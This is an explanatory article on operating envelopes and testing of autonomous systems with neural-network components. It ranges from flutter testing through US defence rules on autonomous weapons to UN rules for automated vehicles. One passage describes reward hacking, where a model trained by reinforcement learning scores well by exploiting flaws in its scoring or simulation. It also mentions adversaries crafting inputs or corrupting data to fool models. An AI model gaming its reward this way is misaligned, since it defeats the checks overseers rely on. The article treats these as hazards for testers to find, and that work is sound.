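# Operating envelopes and pre-fielding tests for autonomous systems with machine-learned components

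## What an operating envelope is and why learned components strain it

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions, including weather, terrain, speeds, tasks and threats, in which a system is designed to perform as claimed. Before anyone relies on the system, testers measure how its performance varies across those conditions. This work, called test characterisation, shows where the system performs well, where it performs poorly and the limits beyond which nobody should use it, whereas a pass-or-fail check covers only a single requirement. These results matter a great deal for autonomous systems, which carry out a task without a person continuously at the controls. An autonomous vehicle that runs into fog slows down only if its design makes it do so, whereas a human driver slows down even if nobody tested the car in fog.

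Engineers developed such maps for machines whose behaviour follows from mechanics and aerodynamics. Many autonomous systems now also contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour results from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The established methods rely on an assumption that such a component may not satisfy. Aircraft testing shows this assumption most clearly.

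### The flight envelope

The term dates from the early days of test flying. A flight envelope sets limits on an aircraft's airspeed, altitude and load factor, which is the ratio of lift to weight, $n = L/W$, and which a pilot feels as "g". Engineers can calculate much of the envelope before the first flight. Take the low-speed edge. A wing stalls when it can no longer produce the lift that the aircraft needs, and the most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of airspeed. An aircraft that stalls at speed $V_s$ in level flight, where $n = 1$, therefore stalls at $V_s\sqrt{n}$ in a manoeuvre at load factor $n$. If $V_s$ is 100 knots, the figure is about 141 knots in a 2 g turn and 200 knots at 4 g. A test pilot who measures the level stall and checks the formula in a turn or two has good grounds for believing the whole curve, including the load factors that nobody flew. (The formula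 takes the wing's maximum lift coefficient to be constant. That stops being true as the aircraft nears the speed of sound, but aerodynamicists know that it does, and roughly why.)

The high-speed edge is more dangerous because of flutter, an unstable oscillation in which air forces and the structure's elasticity and mass reinforce one another, often until something breaks. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, recounts that early crews tested an aircraft's stability by flying it to its maximum speed. In 1935 Von Schlippe, in Germany, instead used a rotating unbalanced weight to shake the structure in flight at its resonant frequencies. He did this at progressively higher airspeeds and plotted the size of the response against airspeed. The response at resonance is roughly proportional to $1/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the damping, and flutter begins where the damping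 falls to zero. The curve therefore climbs steeply as the aircraft approaches its flutter speed, so Von Schlippe could estimate that speed from flights below it.

Today engineers analyze the aircraft first, often with wind-tunnel models and ground vibration tests, and make the final check in flight. NASA (2026) describes envelope expansion as taking an aircraft faster and higher while validating its safety and performance. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, one method starts at low speed with a deliberately cautious estimate of the flutter speed from a model. Estimates from flight data become accurate only close to flutter. Another Tech Briefs article places the edge of the envelope where the engines can push the aircraft no faster, or where the damping trends, with a 15% margin, indicate that flutter may be near.

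NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft for quiet supersonic flight, shows how few flights it can take to expand an operating envelope. It reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet on 12 June 2026, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). It had made 25 flights by 21 August, and NASA (2026) explains that each one also gave the team data to validate its models and predictions. In Newswav's *NASA’s X-59 Advances Flight Testing Across All Speeds And Altitudes*, project manager Cathy Bahm explains that the team first went as high and fast as it could, to investigate the riskier region, and worked through the lower and slower region afterwards. This order departs from small steps outward, but it is reasonable for a team that has a model of the region it skipped.

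Aircraft can also behave unexpectedly. Kehoe warns that testers must still fly close to the flutter speed to detect trouble, that damping trends cannot be extrapolated accurately, and that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. In 1938, a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during tests using Von Schlippe's method, probably because the equipment for shaking the aircraft and measuring its response was inadequate. In a 1950s test, small rockets on the airframe set off flutter 5 knots below a speed at which rudder kicks had earlier failed to do so. An uneventful test point is therefore evidence of safety only if the test would have exposed the fault. Aircraft engineers can, however, use theory to identify which quantity to watch and where to expect abrupt change.

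### A supply truck with one learned part

In an invented example, an uncrewed truck carries water, fuel and spare parts along unpaved roads between a depot and a forward camp. Its obstacle detector is a neural network that takes each image from a road-facing camera and reports whether a person, vehicle, fallen tree or other object blocks the way, and how far away it is. The braking system is conventional, with hydraulic brakes and control software that programmers wrote line by line, including a rule that applies the brakes when the detector reports an obstacle too close to the truck.

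The brakes resemble the aircraft. On a level road the truck's stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes take hold, $\mu$ the friction between tyre and road, and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. Testers can make runs at a few speeds on dry gravel, wet gravel and mud, work out $t$ and $\mu$ from the results, and trust the formula at the speeds in between. Ice will spoil the prediction, but anyone could have named ice in advance.

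No such formula predicts how the detector will respond to a man in a grey coat against a grey wall. Optics sets an outer limit, since no detector can recognise an object that covers only two pixels. Within that limit, the detector's behaviour depends on how its developers trained it.

### How the detector gets its behaviour

To train the network by supervised learning, the developers collect a large number of road images, and people label each one with the correct answer, such as "person here", "tree there" or "nothing". A learning algorithm then gradually adjusts the network's parameters so that its outputs match the labels more closely. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), computer-vision models can have up to hundreds of millions of parameters. These parameters generally have no straightforward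 meaning in terms of the problem, so an inspector cannot read through them, as they could with the braking software, to find the part that deals with trees.

In reinforcement learning, developers let a model make a sequence of choices, often in simulation, and score the whole attempt instead of supplying a correct answer for each input. A team might train a model this way to steer the truck around potholes. The tester then also has to worry about reward hacking, where the model may learn to score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or the simulation, using a method that is useless on a real road.

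Developers divide their labelled images into training, validation and test data. The learning algorithm uses the training data to adjust the network's parameters. The developers use the validation data to monitor and steer training, and keep the test data apart until the end, when they measure the finished network on it. This separation guards against overfitting, in which a network picks up accidental features of its training images and then does badly on new ones. Validation scores cannot replace the final test, because the developers have already made choices that favour the validation images. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of the collection for testing, and they can reserve a further share for outside testers.

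If all the training and test images come from the same roads in the same summer, a good test score shows only how well the network handles similar images. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that an evaluation won't apply to other conditions the system will meet if the test data resemble the training data too closely, and that the model will fail without teaching the evaluators anything useful if the data differ too much. Researchers are still studying how to measure the right degree of resemblance.

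Inputs that differ in kind from the training data are out of distribution. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a ground vehicle designed for American roads with full pavement markings and later used on unmarked roads or in the United Kingdom, where traffic keeps to the other side. That mission is outside the original envelope, and a careful reader of the envelope could notice. The problem is harder to spot when the input falls inside the envelope. Suppose the truck's envelope includes "unpaved roads in daylight" but none of the training images shows dust lit from behind by a low sun. That scene meets the written conditions, so a reader could not tell from the envelope that the training data lack it.

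Once training ends, the developers can freeze the model, as with the truck's detector, so that its parameters no longer change in testing or in use. The alternative is a model that keeps learning in service, but test results for such a system describe it only as it was when tested. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, adapts by avoiding brown surfaces, and then needs a new evaluation on every other kind of brown terrain. Freezing removes that problem, although the model's operating conditions can still change. Freezing also doesn't make the result of training predictable, since two training runs on the same data can produce networks that fail in different cases.

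### Between the test points

Testers can test only some of the conditions in an envelope. For a vehicle operating outdoors, there are far more combinations of light, weather, terrain and traffic than any budget could cover, so testers measure at chosen points and infer the rest. The standard way to choose those points is design of experiments, a family of methods for learning how a result depends on several conditions from a limited number of trials.

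Let $f(x)$ be the performance at condition $x$, and suppose that $f$ changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in $x$. If the test points are a distance $h$ apart, every condition between two of them is within $h/2$ of a tested condition, so its performance is within $Kh/2$ of a measured value. Closer spacing gives a tighter bound. This inference requires knowing $K$, which for the brakes comes from the stopping-distance formula.

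A $K$ usually exists for the detector too. Most neural networks compute continuous functions, and testers can use the parameters alone to calculate an upper limit on how fast the output changes. For large networks, the simple limits tend to be so high that they allow almost any output between two test points. The truck also acts on a yes-or-no answer, which changes abruptly at the threshold. Testers cannot safely estimate $K$ from the test results either, because good scores at two neighbouring points do not reveal a narrow failure between them. The Department of Defense makes this objection to design of experiments in its AI guidebook. The methods assume that the response is continuous and that the variation at the tested points is enough to bound interpolation errors. They therefore tend to overestimate the predictability of systems with learned components and to miss their worst behaviour.

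A less obvious difficulty is defining $x$. An aircraft tester sets airspeed and altitude, which are also variables in the equations that govern the aircraft. A tester of the truck sets the distance to a dummy, the time of day and the amount of dust, but the network's input is an array of pixel values. Two runs with the same test card produce different arrays because a cloud has moved or the truck has stopped a few inches to the left. Many networks are brittle, meaning that a very small change in input can sharply change the output. With such a network, a tester may be unable to reproduce a failure even by repeating the run with great care.

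A network may also give right answers for a bad reason. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes a hypothetical vision component that triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. On a course where only the stop signs are red, that component would pass every test. An engineer who interpolated between those results to predict its behavior in untested conditions would wrongly assume that the component recognizes stop signs.

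All this changes the shape of the envelope. Physical systems also have sharp changes in behaviour, and the AI guidebook gives two examples, the behaviour of aircraft near Mach 1 and the steep decline of a two-way voice conversation as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Physics explains the first and human factors research explains the second, so testers know where to add test points. The Department of Defense finds that in most cases of machine learning, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. Failures can be scattered among conditions well inside the envelope instead of clustering at its edge, which makes them hard to find and nearly as hard to describe to the soldier who sends the truck out.

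The AI guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly for the reasons above and partly because it expects models to be retrained continually, which does not apply to a frozen model. Aircraft were never tested at every speed and altitude either, but testers could fly a few points and rely on theory to cover the rest. Learned components lack such a theory. This matters less for average performance across many scenes, which may vary smoothly enough with distance or light for the old methods to capture it, as the guidebook allows. For the worst cases, the guidebook recommends a separate search in which each result guides the choice of the next test. A truck that misses one kind of pedestrian every time could still detect obstacles well on average but would do very badly in a worst-case search.

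### What the tests are for

Testing has two broad purposes, which people outside the field often confuse. Developmental testing looks for faults while the developers can still fix them. Engineers mostly run it, under controlled conditions. They test the detector alone on stored images and the brakes on a test track, then the whole truck on a closed road. In operational testing, representative users try the system in realistic conditions, so the drivers and mechanics of a supply unit would load the truck, send it out in bad weather and deal with whatever happened.

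Testers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it meets the users' need in the most realistic setting they can arrange. If the specification requires the detector to report a standing adult at a certain distance, and it does, the testers have verified that requirement. The truck can still fail validation if the people on the supply road are often sitting, or are children, or lead goats. Validation data in machine learning are part of training, and a model that scores well on them has not undergone validation in the tester's sense. A learned component can meet its specification and still fall far short of the users' need, because no one can write a complete specification of what a person looks like, which is a large part of the reason for using a learned component.

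Before fielding the truck, which means releasing it for real use, someone has to decide which claims about it to believe. A few runs and a formula can support the claim that it stops within the calculated distance on dry gravel. No set of runs gives the same support to the similar-sounding claim that the detector reports a person on the road anywhere in the envelope. Between these two are weaker claims about average performance, narrower conditions, or what the truck does when the detector fails. Which claims about such a system can its testers support before fielding, and with what evidence?

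## What defence rules require before fielding

The supply truck is unarmed, so it falls outside the best-known American policy on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers weapon systems that choose or attack targets with some autonomy, including guided munitions, but excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and mines. If the army mounted a gun on the truck and let software pick the targets, the directive would apply from the design stage onwards. A separate manual on operational testing applies to the truck whether or not it is armed.

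Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Newer documents often use the name Department of War, which has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since an executive order of September 2025.

### What tests of an autonomous weapon must show

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. Both kinds of weapon must go through verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational tests.

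The tests must give the Department of Defense sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. This standard is demanding for a learned component because an enemy can make the conditions that cause errors more common than they are in ordinary use. Suppose a network misidentifies one vehicle in 200 during a representative test. If the enemy works out what those vehicles had in common, perhaps a tarpaulin over the turret, they can cover all their vehicles the same way, and the one-in-200 error rate no longer applies. An adequate test therefore needs a team that plays the enemy and adapts its countermeasures after each run.

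The weapon must also complete its attacks within a period, an area and other environmental and operational limits that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request operator input. These limits are part of an operating envelope, and programmers can enforce some of them without relying on the network. For example, a timer can end an attack after ten minutes, and a position check can end it at a boundary if jamming has not corrupted the navigation signal. An environmental limit such as "no heavy dust" is harder to enforce because the weapon must detect the dust, possibly with another learned component that also needs testing.

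Finally, the weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Failure here includes the effects of decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it gives no number for "acceptable". It lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the aims of research, which suggests that the department had no agreed thresholds in 2023. The under secretary for research and engineering must also oversee the writing of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI elements, the corresponding duty is to write testable requirements for applying the department's ethical principles. Testers must still confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the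 strictness of that check depends largely on what the developers put into those requirements.

After initial operational testing, programmes must test any later change to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. They must also characterise the weapon's behaviour in each new operating state, such as a new search mode. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The rules on states and transitions suit software that programmers wrote as a set of modes, but retraining a target-recognition network may alter what the weapon fires at without changing any mode or transition. The general rule on changes covers retraining but does not specify how much testing a retrained network needs.

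### Senior review and waivers

Unless an autonomous weapon falls into an exempt category, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department acquired it, so a programme cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype.

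Before development, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the weapon's design respects the limits on time and area and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a test plan rigorous enough for the harm an unintended attack could do. Before fielding, they check that tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that monitoring is in place to catch changes in the environment, the input data or the way units use the weapon.

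The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A quick correction to hand-written code can be small, but correcting a neural network may require retraining, which can change behaviour unrelated to the fault. The faster engineers make such a correction, the less they know about its side effects. To meet both requirements, a programme needs a large set of repeatable tests that it can rerun overnight.

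Semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of operator-supervised defensive weapon are exempt from the senior review. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down a salvo of incoming missiles would normally be exempt if a sailor is watching and can stop it. The department also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", and it would be difficult to set one for a retrained network.

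In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers the review and its criteria but not the directive's separate section on testing, so on a plain reading a weapon with a waiver must still undergo realistic developmental and operational tests. In practice, though, fewer senior people would ask to see the results. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policy documents, summarises a legislative text that would require the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice would have to include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

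There is little public evidence about how the review works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or programmes had obtained waivers. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers have ever sent a programme back for more testing.

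Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to a change of verb in the 2023 edition of the directive. The new text replaces "shall", which expresses a legal obligation, with "will", which merely suggests that something is certain to happen. A Pentagon official said at a briefing that the department had not intended a change. The kind of document probably matters more than the verb. A directive is an order from the department's leadership to its own staff. It binds them while it is in force, but the leadership can rewrite it, and people outside the department have little means of enforcing it.

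### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole directive, although much of the public debate has been about its definitions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an updated directive, with a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so a programme office should check which edition is in force before relying on a paragraph of the 2023 text.

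The definitions determine which systems need tests under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the department treat the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under the 2023 text, a program that ranks targets for a human to choose from counts at most as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is as a gap, but favours updating the definitions over replacing them entirely.

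The White House memorandum also defines robustness more broadly than the 2023 directive, as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers cannot demonstrate this if they stay within the operating envelope. The memorandum called for standardised test methods for AI in national security within 120 days, which officials would review before any publication. It also includes an instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but does not identify them.

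That pairing worried Senator Ruben Gallego, who questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on their own side (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an adversary might deliberately manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, which could cost the United States access to bases or airspace abroad. In testing terms, he was raising the problem of adaptive adversaries, but here the enemy might aim to cause a diplomatic rupture, for which wrecking a few vehicles would be enough.

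### Manual 5000.101 and the withheld test set

The directive requires realistic tests of weapons but doesn't explain how to run them on a trained model. The Department of Defense sets out more detailed rules in Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing independently of the programmes, wrote the manual. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. For AI-enabled systems, the manual extends this testing to attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its data or crafting inputs to fool it.

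A programme must have a plan that identifies four kinds of dataset. Besides the usual training and validation data, the plan includes a test set that developers share with testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The manual adds an independent test set, which shares no examples with the other datasets and is never given to the developers. This set must represent operational conditions and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It must also mix examples like those in training with out-of-distribution examples that show how the model responds to change. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both.

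A calculation shows why the developers should not see it. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of the truck's detector, each of which is right on exactly 90 percent of road images in the long run. The team scores every version on the same 1,000 test images and keeps the best. The score of one version has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

and the highest of 100 independent scores lies on average about $2.5\sigma$ above the mean. The team will therefore report roughly 92.4 percent for a detector that is no better than the other 99. Real versions tend to fail on the same images, which makes the inflation smaller, but more rounds of selection make it larger. On images that played no part in the choice, the winner would again score about 90 percent. Nobody in this example cheated, which is why asking developers to be honest does not solve the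 problem.

To keep the set independent, the programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to hold back the data. The set still becomes less independent with use, because each time a model fails and returns for another attempt, the result gives its developers a little information about what is in the set. The manual provides for the set to grow over time, which helps, but this is on a list of things that tests of the model "may include". Tests of the model as integrated with the rest of the system are on a "must include" list. A programme can therefore do little testing of the network on its own, provided that it tests the network inside the truck. Yet a programme can run tens of thousands of trials on stored images, while few could afford a thousand runs with a real truck.

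Testers must also define criteria for when they have tested enough. The Department of Defense gives two examples of adequacy measures. One is the diversity of the test data, meaning how similar or dissimilar they are to the training data. The other is whether the combinations of features found in the operational environment also occur in the test data. The truck example shows why testers need both. Underwater photographs would score high on dissimilarity but be useless for testing the truck, and a comparison with real roads would expose the problem. That comparison would also reveal that the data contain dust and low sun but never both together. However, it covers only the features that somebody thought to record, and "grey coat against grey wall" is unlikely to be one of them. The manual sets no passing score for either measure, so each programme chooses its own.

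Test plans must address any conditions in a realistic environment that might push the system outside its expected parameters and "quantified bounds". Testers do this by "identifying and prioritizing test cases within the specific performance envelope(s)", so the programme must define the envelope numerically before anyone can write the test plan. Searching inside the envelope for conditions that push the system out of bounds is sensible for a learned component, which can fail far from any edge. Testers also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, both across the envelope and when the system exits it. This is the main way the rules address what happens after an exit.

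The Department of Defense also requires test organisations to specify the full range of conditions of use and to justify, with evidence, the performance they expect across that range. This may be the hardest requirement in the manual to meet. The stopping-distance formula justifies the performance expected of the truck's brakes. For the detector, the manual requires an argument and names techniques that might contribute to one, such as combinatorial testing, which systematically tests interactions among input conditions. The manual does not explain what would justify confidence in untested conditions.

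### Systems outside the manual

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, which it describes as the most mature area for these test procedures. It states that it does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI, and that the department will update it when procedures for them mature. This is a large exclusion, because reinforcement learning is a common way to train a machine to manoeuvre, and generative models can write plans or turn a commander's words into instructions for a machine.

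The boundary is also awkward to apply. Suppose the truck has an obstacle detector trained on labelled images and a steering component trained by reinforcement learning to avoid potholes. The manual covers the detector and excludes the steering component, yet it also tells testers to consider the combined outcomes of all the models in a system. The truck's path past a pedestrian depends on both components. The manual also lists hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, among the things that may take a system outside its bounds. Hallucinations occur mainly in generative AI, which the manual excludes.

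The excluded systems are still subject to operational testing. The department's general instruction on the subject applies to them, and so does Directive 3000.09 if they are weapons. Their testers lack only the specific procedures, including the one for the withheld dataset, which they can still adopt voluntarily. An unseen test set is at least as important for a generative model as for the truck's detector, because the model's developers may have trained it on a large part of the public internet.

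The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve deviations from the manual's procedures for any programme on that office's oversight list.

### Guidance and the timing of test policy

The two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems, are guidance, unlike the directive and the manual. The directive requires developmental tests of autonomous weapons, but a programme may use methods other than those the guidebooks recommend for finding faults. A programme must keep an independent dataset for operational testing, but it may choose whether to run the searches for worst-case failures that the AI guidebook recommends during development.

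The early stages matter a great deal for a learned component because testers may need material that belongs to the contractor. Under Manual 5000.101, the test organisations work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the training data, trained parameters and training methods. Without such terms, the testers may have no right to see the training data, in which case they cannot measure how far the test images differ from the training images.

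*Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that this could happen often. The report covers weapons testing in general, not AI. GAO compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test iteratively, collect users' opinions throughout, and use digital twins, virtual copies of the product that engineers update as it develops. The department's policies for urgent purchases and for software contained some of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and for the faster "middle tier" route, which together account for most of its spending on weapons acquisition, largely lacked them.

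GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers should contribute to a programme's acquisition strategy. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, that the Navy should require agreements on continuing feedback from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026. A contractor could train, freeze and retrain a network many times before all the planned policy revisions are finished. The testing offices in the secretary's organisation planned to revise their policies by the end of 2026, the Army and Navy by the end of 2027, and the acquisition office by January 2028.

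NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by congressional auditors, which found that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Because guidelines are not binding as a directive is, a project can ignore them without needing a waiver, and so without leaving a record that it did.

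### The Senate committee's text

Congress could put some of these rules into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would make the directive's senior review a legal requirement and add criteria for verification, validation and testing. The department could then no longer abolish the review by issuing a new directive.

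The draft would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. This phrase is central to the directive but has never been clearly defined. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would need to keep records of its target-selection data and logic. These requirements are easier to test than whether a level of judgment is "appropriate". For example, a tester can press the stop button and time the response. Logging the data that went into a neural network's decision is also straightforward, but recording its "logic" may not be, because the record of a network's calculation is a long list of numbers that does not explain why it chose a target.

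Testers can estimate how a weapon behaves in conditions they thought of, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses from the field would help reveal conditions they did not. The committee gave the operational test office the task of ensuring that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries, though the Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee's draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

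A provision in a committee draft binds the department only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it into law, and negotiators often rewrite such provisions before then.

### British policy and the legal review of weapons

The United Kingdom's counterpart is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an internal Ministry of Defence rulebook. It applies to AI across the armed forces and the ministry, so it would cover even an unarmed British supply truck with a learned detector. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, contrasts the standard of "appropriate human oversight" in version 1.1 of JSP 936 (November 2024) with the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

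The two phrases may call for different evidence. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and then have no further contact with the weapon, in which case the tests have to show that the commander could have known what it would do. Oversight, on an ordinary reading, continues while the weapon operates, so tests need to show that a person watching it can notice a mistake and has time to stop it. A loitering munition that nobody can recall might meet the American standard and fail the British one, although both governments have wide discretion in interpreting "appropriate".

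International law underlies both policies. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This obligation binds the United Kingdom, which is a party to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. Article 36 creates no international body to check the reviews, and it does not require states to publish them.

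With an ordinary gun or bomb, the lawyer needs to know how accurately it hits what someone aims at. The person aiming it decides whether the target is lawful. An autonomous weapon automates part of that decision. The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, so the lawyer has to ask the testers how often the weapon mistakes a civilian object for a target, and in what conditions.

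An average error rate does not answer this. Take an invented missile that searches an area and attacks every vehicle it classifies as military. Let $r$ be the share of military vehicles that it recognises, $f$ the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly classifies as military, and $\pi$ the share of all vehicles in the area that are military. The share of its attacks that fall on civilian vehicles is then

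$$q = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + r\pi}$$

With $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, about 1 percent of the attacks hit civilian vehicles if half the vehicles in the area are military. If 2 percent are military, the figure is 34 percent. The missile and its test scores are the same in both cases. A reviewer could reasonably find the missile lawful for use against an armoured column in a desert and unlawful over a busy road, and the wording "in some or all circumstances" allows for such a finding. The finding depends on how well the circumstances are described, which is one reason a legal review needs a written operating envelope.

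The formula also assumes that $f$ is the same everywhere, which won't be true for a learned component. If the missile's errors occur at random, 1 percent is a fair description of the risk to any civilian driver. But if the missile attacks every bus of one type and no other civilian vehicles, the average is still 1 percent in an area where one civilian vehicle in a hundred is such a bus. Predictability in the legal sense is closer to knowing which vehicles the missile will wrongly attack than to knowing its average error rate. A single accuracy figure therefore doesn't give the reviewer enough information, and testers who find no pattern in the errors should explain how thoroughly they looked for one.

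The review also covers one version of the model. It is debatable whether a retrained network counts as a "new weapon" under Article 36, particularly if the missile around it has not changed. The need for a new legal review is clearer in American programmes, because the directive requires one when the department modifies an autonomous weapon as well as when it acquires one.

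## What civil safety regulators require before approval

A civilian version of the supply truck, sold for use on public roads, would have to satisfy civil safety rules instead of defence ones. Regulators have been writing rules for automated road vehicles, aircraft and ships at about the same time. None of the three sets has full legal force yet, and they treat learned components very differently.

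| | Road vehicles | Aircraft in Europe | Cargo ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the envelope | Manufacturer | Applicant | Whoever submits the ship for approval |
| Main evidence | Safety case, audits, and virtual, track and road tests | Evidence on data, training and performance, linked to a safety assessment | Risk assessment, simulation, system tests and full-scale trials |
| Who checks it | An approval authority in Europe; in the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles | The aviation authority | The flag state, or an organisation it recognises |
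| Special rules for learned components | None yet | Detailed, but only proposed | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Global text established; parallel regulation open to objections | Proposal | Voluntary since July |

### Road vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which do all the driving while active. The texts have matching technical requirements but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries that don't require government approval before sale, such as the United States. According to session reports in *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, those voting for the global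 regulation included China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Neither text yet binds a manufacturer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force about a month after the vote. However, a United Nations treaty notice dated 30 July (2026) gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027. The global regulation already exists, but each country decides how much of it to put into national law. A country that finds it cannot adopt the regulation notifies the World Forum in writing, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

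*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States almost certainly won't adopt the UN text. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective, and the UN drafters deliberately avoided that kind of standard. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on the safety case and testing, and is taking comments until at least July 2027.

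The manufacturer declares the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, including the roads, weather, light and other traffic. A manufacturer can therefore make its task easier by declaring fewer conditions. Deciding what belongs in the description can be hard. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* records that in May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts left the change of definition for later discussion.

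#### The safety case and its evidence

Every manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, making people responsible for them and reviewing changes, from development through to vehicles already on the road. Internal and external auditors inspect it periodically. They can establish whether anyone at the company would have noticed that the training images lacked dust, or whether a retrained neural network could reach customers without fresh tests, but they cannot establish that a particular network recognises pedestrians. Evidence about process matters more for a learned component than for a brake, because an inspector learns less from examining a finished network than from examining a finished brake.

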